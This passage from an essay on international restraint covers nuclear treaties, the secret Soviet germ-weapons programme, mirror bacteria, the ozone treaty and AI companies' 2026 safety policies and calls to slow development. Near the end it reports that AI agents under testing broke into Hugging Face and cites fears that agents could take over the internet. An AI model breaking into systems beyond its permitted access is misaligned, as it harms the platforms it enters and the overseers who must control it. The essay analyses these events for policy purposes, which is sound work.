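Cuts in the largest arsenals came later still. Under a treaty signed in 1991, each side cut its deployed strategic weapons to about 6,000. The New START treaty of 2010 lowered the limit to 1,550 and allowed each side up to eighteen inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep to the limits.

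New START, the last treaty that set legally binding limits on American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, at the end of the only extension it allowed. In September 2025 President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Such a promise may serve both countries, since neither gains much from a few hundred more warheads. But satellites can count missile silos far more easily than the warheads inside them, and both countries have spare warheads they could load onto their existing missiles. China, whose arsenal is smaller but growing, never accepted the limits. The United States and Russia are as exposed to each other's weapons as they were in 1972, but each has lost most of its assurance about what the other is doing.

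## The record on biological weapons

Limits on nuclear weapons lasted longest where each side could check on the other. The treaty banning biological weapons has never had inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which helped write it, violated it from the day it took effect. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the treaty existed.

### The American decision of 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would not use biological weapons, would dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. Three months later he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things make. He did not ask other countries to do the same first. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

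Nixon's advisers thought that germs added little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and a change of wind can carry them back over the side that released them. By William Safire's later account, Nixon told him, then his speechwriter, that the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. American trials at sea in the 1960s had also shown that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas, at far less cost than a nuclear bomb. The advisers worried that if the United States continued its weapons program, it might show poorer states a cheap way to carry out mass killing, and that some of them might use it against Americans.

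Both reasons are selfish. Nixon also said in public that such weapons could start global epidemics and harm future generations, and he may have hoped to quiet critics of the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. But he kept chemical weapons, which the armed forces valued more. His formal order, the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, retained them to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if deterrence failed.

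For the United States, then, the choice about biological weapons was close to the game of harmony, in which holding back is better whatever the rival does. Most of Oppenheimer's committee had argued much the same about the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and lost. This time the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, favoured restraint.

Restraint that requires little sacrifice also does little to deter cheating. Gauthier's two nations keep their pact because each expects that if it cheats, the other will rearm. The United States did not want biological weapons even if the Soviet Union had them, so it could not convincingly threaten to rebuild them.

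### A treaty and a secret programme

Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971 and then worked out the final text with the United States. Leitenberg notes that the two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

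At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev approved a huge expansion of a biological weapons programme that had begun in 1928. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated ever. The programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, spread across the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a new organization called Biopreparat. According to a summary from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat looked civilian, but the government had set it up to run Ferment, a secret project that used genetic engineering to create germs unknown in nature.

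Seven or eight of the plants were for use in a crisis and could together have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for a major war. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, though its stockpiles still held only traditional strains. Soviet bombers could not carry the agents to the American mainland outside Alaska, so Leitenberg concludes that the targets must have been in Europe and China.

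### How the secret came out

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions publicly the next year but could not prove them, and some Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief at the time of the accident, conceded that the military was responsible. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed the victims' families and showed in 1994 that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site on a single day. Farm animals had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

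The programme as a whole stayed hidden after the accident until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its main laboratories, defected to Britain in October 1989. In March 1990 the American and British governments formally asked the Soviet Union to end the programme. From May 1990 to July 1991 they pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about it as many as fifteen times, without success. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about the programme while he was denying it.

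Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the biological weapons program existed and promised to close it. That September Russia agreed to give the United States and Britain access to its military laboratories, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. American and European aid worked better than pressure, because the aid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work also gave foreigners access to them. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Russia says that it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them, but Western officials still have doubts, according to *Russia Biological Overview* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

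### Why Soviet leaders cheated

Soviet leaders may have expanded their biological weapons programme partly because they thought the Americans were cheating too. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its weapons programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. Soviet leaders approved the expansion a few months later.

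Historians have reached somewhat different conclusions about the deception's effect. In a 2012 history, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote that it may have led to the great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. These conclusions could both be true if the false stories made the anthrax programme larger but Soviet leaders would have cheated anyway. The Central Committee papers that Leitenberg saw never mention the deception, though the earliest dates from 1986.

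Some insiders seem to have believed in an American programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no sign of one. Regular inspections could have corrected that belief much earlier. But the belief was also convenient for people whose work depended on it, and Soviet intelligence never located the supposed programme.

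Soviet planners also saw more to gain from biological weapons than the Americans did. They expected to use them in a major war, and new genetic techniques might produce strains that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics. They prepared smallpox as a weapon even though it could have spread back into the Soviet Union. Both superpowers had enough nuclear weapons to answer any germ attack, yet the United States concluded that it did not need biological weapons, while the Soviet Union built more. Prudent governments in similar positions can therefore disagree about whether a weapon is worth having.

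The chance of being caught was low, and so was the penalty. Suppose a secret programme is worth 2 to a state, whether or not anyone discovers it, and the penalty for exposure is 10. The state can then expect to gain from cheating if the chance of exposure is below 20%. If the penalty is only 1, it gains even when exposure is certain. The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for some seventeen years after the signing. In models of competing companies, a delay of a year or two in detecting cheating can be enough to undo restraint. When the Soviet programme was exposed, the American and British governments mostly protested in private.

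Finally, parts of the Soviet state had their own interest in the programme. Leitenberg attributes its survival to a few senior scientists in the Academy of Sciences, a directorate of the General Staff and officials of the commission that oversaw the arms industry. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind under Stalin, and military money offered scientists a way to rebuild it. By 1990 the country as a whole had much to gain from better relations with the West and little from germ weapons. But military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo about the programme, and Gorbachev depended on hardliners for support as the Soviet bloc broke up. Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officials in charge but never did. The US government's control was also imperfect. The White House had not known that its own agencies were telling Moscow that the United States was breaking its word.

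### Inspections that never came

Members of the convention tried to add inspections in the 1990s. By the spring of 2001 they had a compromise text that would have required states to declare their most important biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. A new international body could have visited those sites and investigated suspected violations. The United States rejected the text in July, and the other members did not go ahead on their own.

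American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss violations, because a plant that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. They also argued that inspectors would see company secrets and sensitive defensive work. They had some grounds for both worries. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, to find out whether a terrorist or a hostile state could do so unnoticed. Inspectors might well have asked the United States to explain such a project. Gauthier's argument that each side gains by making its own violations easy to detect applies less well to a country that will refrain from making the weapons whatever others do. Such a country gives up secrets to the inspectors, but nothing it learns about others would change its choice.

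Even weak inspections might have exposed a programme as large as the Soviet one. Suppose inspectors have a 1% chance each year of uncovering any given illegal site, and these chances are independent. A programme with 45 sites has a 36% chance of being exposed within one year and a 90% chance within five. A single hidden laboratory has only about a 5% chance of being exposed within five years. Such inspections would have made it much riskier for a state to prepare for a major war, but would have done little to find a terrorist group.

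The convention has 189 members but still no inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). A working group has spent four years on ways to strengthen it, including a body to review new science and a path towards verification. In August 2026 the group made progress on the science body but remained divided over trade in biological materials and technology, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some states want easier access for peaceful uses, and others want to keep the right to refuse it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states similarly accepted restraint in exchange for technology.

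The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to agree on a report that week so that the convention's review conference could adopt it in 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). He warned that AI and other advances were making the means of biological destruction easier to obtain. If small groups can do what once required a government, an agreement among prudent states will cover less of the danger, and each state will have to monitor its own laboratories and companies more closely.

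### Mirror bacteria

Scientists have been asking for restraint on another biological danger, mirror bacteria, before any state has shown that it wants the technology. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) puts the ability to do so at least a decade away.

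Immune systems evolved to recognize ordinary bacteria and might fail to stop mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail too. Mirror bacteria could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. Most existing antibiotics would not work against them. The WHO thinks new drugs and vaccines for people would be extremely difficult to develop and distribute, and that protecting every threatened species would probably be impossible.

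In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries, including China and the United States, warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. In an accompanying 299-page technical report, they asked funders not to support research on mirror life and researchers to pause it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). Some of them had earlier worked towards creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and they did not believe that anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria.

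Mirror bacteria are about as favourable a case for prudence as one could design. The main benefit anyone has suggested is that they could produce mirror molecules for use in medicines, and WHO expects chemical methods to meet that need. NTI sees no practical benefit. The harm would probably reach whoever made the bacteria. An army can vaccinate its troops against anthrax before using it, but it would have no ready protection against a mirror pathogen. A state that believed the warning would therefore do best not to make mirror bacteria, even if it distrusted its rivals. This reasoning would not apply to terrorists who did not care about their own survival.

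Support for restraint has grown since then, mostly outside governments. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and in 2026 the UN's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to set "red lines", according to the encyclopedia entry *Mirror-image life*. In February 2026 NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly declared that such organisms "should never be created" (NTI, 2026). The British government promised in July to work on identifying and reducing the risks, including through international talks (the newsletter GCBR Organization Updates, 2026). None of these recommendations and promises binds a state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with voluntary commitments and an international code of conduct, which could prepare the way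 for stronger action by governments.

Agreement has been easier on not building mirror organisms than on limiting the research that leads up to them. Individual mirror molecules break down slowly in the body, so they could make valuable long-lasting drugs, and the scientists who issued the warning do not want to stop that work. But some of the same research would also help someone build a mirror organism. Some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. That would give states a clear danger point, which greatly helped the volunteers in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. But states would have to give up more than under a ban on mirror bacteria, because a mirror ribosome could make useful proteins more cheaply, and a country that gave it up might see a rival's drug companies profit from it.

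## The ozone treaty

States that renounce mirror bacteria give up very little, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a business worth billions of dollars when governments agreed to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. CFCs were cheap and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The protocol is the best-documented case in which self-interest led states to agree to a worldwide treaty.

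In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1998. In 1990 members decided to end CFC production by 2000. Nearly every country joined, and global emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals fell by more than 95%, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), which compares the ozone treaty with the first climate treaty to set limits.

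### What acting alone was worth

Within the Reagan administration in the spring of 1987, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted strict controls, but the budget office distrusted them. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987), a memorandum from the president's economic advisers, helped to settle the matter. Moore calculated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 993,000 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. Moore valued those lives at $1.3 trillion and estimated that the controls would cost at most $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. Five days later, *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a paper for the cabinet-level Domestic Policy Council, called the costs of inaction "potentially enormous".

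The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) compared the treaty with the same cuts by the United States alone. The table combines its dollar figures with the ozone forecasts that Sunstein reports:

| | Ozone lost by 2050 | Ozone lost by 2100 | Benefit to Americans | Cost to Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% | – | – |
| United States cuts alone | 10.4% | 49% | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
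| Countries cut under the treaty | 1.9% | 1.2% | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

Acting alone would have brought the United States benefits worth 65 times the cost, even though it would mostly have delayed the damage. The American government was therefore close to playing the game of harmony. But cuts by other countries were worth a further $2.2 trillion to Americans, which gave their government a selfish reason to persuade everyone else to join.

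Some of these benefits go to people not yet born, and the EPA discounted the future at only 2% a year, so the figures reflect some altruism towards later generations of Americans. At 6%, a benefit fifty years away counts for about a seventh as much as at 2%, but the EPA found that preventing cancer deaths was still worth about twelve times the cost of the treaty.

The estimated death toll may also be too high. The EPA predicted 3.7 million extra deaths among Americans born before 2075 if nobody controlled CFCs. Sunstein, building on a 1997 Canadian study, gives a rough estimate that the treaty would prevent only 333,500 deaths worldwide by 2060. The earlier end date explains part of the difference, because most of the predicted ozone loss comes after 2050. *Doomsday Déjà vu*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects the claim that the treaty averted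 a crisis at minimal cost. But even if the true benefits were a tenth of the EPA's estimate, acting alone would still have brought the United States benefits worth more than six times the cost.

### Why DuPont changed sides

The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. It spent a decade arguing that the science was too uncertain to justify regulation, but in September 1986 it endorsed international limits. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes this change largely to the company's commercial interests.

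American shoppers turned against spray cans in the 1970s, and in 1978 the United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs. European governments did not follow. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market, and the resulting overcapacity held down prices for more than a decade. By the mid-1980s DuPont was making little money on its main CFCs.

DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were either toxic or too expensive to compete while CFCs remained legal, so it stopped funding the research. A worldwide limit on CFCs would create a market for substitutes. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers could bear the higher price because the coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that in 1980 DuPont patented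 a way to make the leading substitute, and that it applied for more than twenty further patents around the time of the treaty.

DuPont said it was following the science. Profit alone does not explain the timing, since CFCs had been a poor business for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which alarmed the public and made strict American regulation likely. The following summer, two DuPont scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. In March 1988, less than a week after an expert panel reported losses over the northern hemisphere too, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The danger and the threat of regulation gave the company reason to stop, and it could profit from selling substitutes.

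The profits were smaller than DuPont had hoped. Electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions. Congress taxed the windfall from rising CFC prices and restricted some of the substitutes.

### Making it costly to stay out

Other governments did not share the American calculation at first. European companies had gained from the American aerosol ban, and Britain defended its producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. The 50% cut was a compromise between an American proposal for 95% and a European one for a freeze. Poorer countries used few CFCs but wanted more refrigerators. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90% of the CFCs. Many poorer countries also had less to gain, because skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin.

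A treaty among sovereign states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it better to join and comply than to stay out or cheat. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Scott Barrett (1994) built two models of such treaties and found in both that they can do little to improve on the outcome without a treaty.

The ozone treaty did better partly because it banned trade in CFCs between members and non-members. Barrett (1999) explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that such penalties can turn the decision to join into a coordination game, even if the underlying problem is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country saves 10 by staying out, and trade in the affected goods with the whole world is worth 20 to it. If members make up 40% of the world market, it loses only 8 in trade by staying out, so it stays out. If they make up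 60%, it loses 12 and does better to join. The tipping point is half the world market, and countries join once membership passes it.

The negotiators made sure the treaty would start past such a point by having it take effect only after at least eleven countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. The threat of a trade ban was also credible, because members gained by imposing it. The ban kept factories from moving to countries outside the treaty, a risk DuPont had warned about, and protected the market for substitutes.

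Payments lowered the tipping point further. In the example, a payment of 4 to each joining country brings it down to 30%. The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years before they had to make cuts, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to a fund to help with the cost. Sunstein puts the fund's initial size at $400 million, which is tiny compared with the $2.2 trillion Americans stood to gain from other countries' action. India had been planning to expand its production and at first resisted joining, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

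Barrett doubts that payments achieve much without some means of enforcement. They replace the problem of getting countries to make cuts with the problem of getting rich countries to pay, and each rich country would rather let the others pay. But the benefits of the ozone treaty were so large that paying was easy to justify.

The treaty's own effect is harder to judge. Many countries cut their emissions before it took effect and by more than it required, which suggests that it partly formalized cuts they would have made anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compares emissions with and without cooperation and concludes that the treaty had a real effect. Each view can be right about different countries. The United States hardly needed a treaty to make its own first cuts, but it could not have protected the ozone layer for long without the countries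 whose use of ozone-depleting chemicals was growing fastest.

### The same calculation for the climate

Ten years after Montreal, the Kyoto Protocol set limits on the greenhouse gases of industrialized countries. The United States was to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level. Using estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, Sunstein calculates that this would have cost Americans $325 billion and brought them benefits of $12 billion. If the United States had acted alone, the benefit would have been about zero. The treaty set no limits for China and India and would have lowered the temperature in 2100 by only 0.03°C.

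The U.S. Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement like the Kyoto Protocol before negotiators finished it, and the United States never ratified it. Countries that did join often gave up little. Russia promised to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level when they had already fallen to 70% of that level.

Sunstein concludes that the United States acted on its perceived self-interest both times. The climate figures are much less certain than the ozone ones because they depend heavily on the discount rate and the chance of catastrophic warming. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, thought Kyoto's global benefits should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts as cheaply as possible. But governments act on what they believe at the time, and few in Washington believed Kyoto was a good deal for Americans.

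Another objection is that total national costs and benefits are a poor guide to what governments do, because politics does not always follow them. A legal scholar makes this argument in a reply on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*. The two treaties cannot settle the question. With ozone, the national interest aligned with that of the leading producer. With climate, American industry opposed the treaty and Nordhaus and Boyer's influential estimates counted against it, although the Clinton administration's estimates ranged from modest costs to large ones. A better test would be a case in which restraint would benefit a country but ruin its most powerful companies.

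Kyoto was also weakly enforced, as Barrett explains in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009). A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by refusing to accept a limit for that period. Canada expected to exceed its target by about 29% and gave up trying to meet it. Kyoto's limits also lasted only five years, whereas Montreal's were permanent, which let companies invest in substitutes knowing the market would still be there.

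### A leak in eastern China

The most serious known breach of the ozone treaty involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, which members had agreed to stop producing by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a new source in the north. The team estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

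The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found foam makers in ten Chinese provinces who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with wind models, to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

China stepped up its inspections, and emissions dropped quickly. Two papers in *Nature* in 2021 reported that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, to 52,000, between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level. Much of what remained was leaking from old foam and appliances.

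This case is good evidence that outsiders can detect a breach without entering the country responsible. But detection can be slow, and the cheating went on for more than five years before anyone reported it. Scientists could trace it only because they had stations downwind, and they never found the source of part of the increase.

The correction was quick largely because little was at stake. The factories were saving money on foam, and the Chinese government had no strong reason to protect them. By contrast, the Soviet state itself ran the germ weapons program, and Gorbachev did not stop it when Britain and the United States confronted him.

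### Could payments and penalties slow a race?

*How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, a 2024 commentary by Barrett and colleagues, proposes that governments copy the Montreal Protocol's incentives in separate agreements for individual industries, with access to trade for countries that comply and help for poorer ones. The ozone treaty's members used such incentives again in 2016, when they agreed in Kigali to reduce some CFC substitutes that had turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, with help for poorer countries.

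A country could gain more by defecting in a race to develop a powerful technology than in either of these cases. The last country to make CFCs would have had cheap coolant and a shrinking market, but no power over other countries. Suppose that staying out of an agreement is worth 100 to a country instead of 10, because it expects to win a decisive advantage. Trade worth 20 can't persuade it to join, even if every other country is a member. It would also need a payment of more than 80, and its rivals would have to keep paying for as long as the temptation lasted.

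Substitutes matter almost as much. People who gave up CFCs kept their refrigerators, and the companies that made CFCs could sell the replacements. A ban on superintelligence would offer nothing equivalent unless safer systems could provide most of the same benefits. If they could, the companies best at making safer systems might favour a ban for the same reasons DuPont supported one on CFCs.

Because ozone loss builds up over decades, the treaty's members could also start with a modest cut and tighten it as they learned more. They did not wait for proof, since scientists confirmed that chlorine was causing the Antarctic hole only around the time of signing, but an early mistake would have been fairly easy to correct. Five years of undetected CFC-11 production did limited damage, while undetected work on a dangerous technology over the same period could decide a race.

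Trade penalties are also harder to use against a great power. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A country that cuts off a major trading partner hurts itself, and the partner may expect it to give in first. The ozone treaty's tipping point also depended on many countries deciding whether to join an already large market. Two rivals leading a race have no such market to join, and each may be able to manage without the other.

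These incentives could still help with countries that have little chance of winning. Such countries would give up little by joining and might lose a lot if they were cut off from imported equipment. Technology sharing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked on states in a similar position. If the leading countries had already agreed to hold back, trade access and payments could keep others from taking their place and stop companies from moving the work to a country with no rules.

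## What AI companies have done

DuPont supported limits on CFCs once it expected to earn more from the substitutes. The leading AI companies had no substitute to sell in 2026, yet several of their chief executives said development should slow down. Anthropic, whose chief executive led the call, also said it could not slow down much on its own. The companies' safety policies and past pauses give some idea of how much they will give up before their rivals do the same.

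### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the company will take if a model has them. The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and can change them.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outran its safety controls, according to Firstpost. The rule applied regardless of what other companies did. The third version of the policy, released on 24 February, dropped it. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dates from July and cites a collective action problem as the reason. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful ones could no longer do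 useful safety research. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if a model could help someone with basic scientific training to make biological weapons, Anthropic will at least keep its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone, but it promises to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of these recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old policy.

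The two lists differ considerably on AI that speeds up AI research. One of the policy's thresholds is reached when the rate of progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic thinks every developer past that threshold should make a strong argument that even the best-funded attackers could not steal its models, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic itself promises security research, detailed internal logs, tests of its models' behaviour and published reports. It does not promise to stop if the argument fails. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR may not have measured progress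 as the policy does, but Anthropic seems to be near the threshold.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI keeps its safeguards by default but may lower them if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It recommends some precautions to the whole industry and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on what others do.

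Such clauses can be a form of conditional cooperation. The visible pact between Gauthier's two nations works because each keeps its word only as long as the other does. But the starting point matters. OpenAI starts with the safeguards in place and may relax them if a rival lapses, while Anthropic will adopt some precautions only once it is confident that everyone else is doing the same. If two companies each promise to take a costly precaution once they are sure the other has taken it, both can keep their promises forever without doing anything. Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it loosened its policy because it expected rivals to be careless, before their conduct had compelled it to.

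Companies can also use the clauses as excuses, because each decides for itself whether its rivals have fallen short. OpenAI must announce any change, which makes this somewhat harder. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. An agreement would also make some precautions less demanding, since companies under common rules would not need to treat each other as hostile powers when securing their models.

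A promise that a company can withdraw gives its rivals little assurance. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks how far the company broke its word when it abandoned earlier commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes, replies that making specific commitments was a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. That may be true of safety work inside one company, but rivals deciding whether to hold back need to know what the company will do.

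### The call to slow down

In early June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

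On 28 July employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask it to slow development now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that progress may soon require a slowdown but that no company can slow down alone without falling behind.

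On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misbehaving agents could do. The incident caused little damage, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports.

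Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to admitting the evaluators. The rest of the plan needs them most, because models of competition between companies suggest that restraint is fragile when a company can get ahead in secret.

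Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, backed the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development on the day he made it, according to Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips they all use, disagreed.

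On 29 September, two months after AI workers had asked the government for a way to slow the whole industry, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

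### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics have long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that suit established companies. Amodei acknowledges the accusation, but lends it some support when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A paper from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's proposals for a pause as part of a wider strategy that also includes defence work and policy advocacy.

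It is reasonable to suspect that leading AI companies support limits on development to protect their lead. If today's leaders agree on how fast anyone may advance, they can spend less on racing each other and keep their positions. Audits and resident evaluators also take up a larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's. But the rules Amodei has proposed would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most newcomers would escape them. A speed limit on the leaders also gives followers time to catch up, so a leader that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose one. Companies that had nearly caught up before coming under the same limits would have the strongest grounds for complaint.

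A selfish motive would not make the proposal wrong. DuPont stood to profit from the ozone treaty, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer. Motive matters more for predicting what a company will do when safety and profit conflict, and the company's conduct is better evidence of that than the essays it publishes.

### What companies did alone

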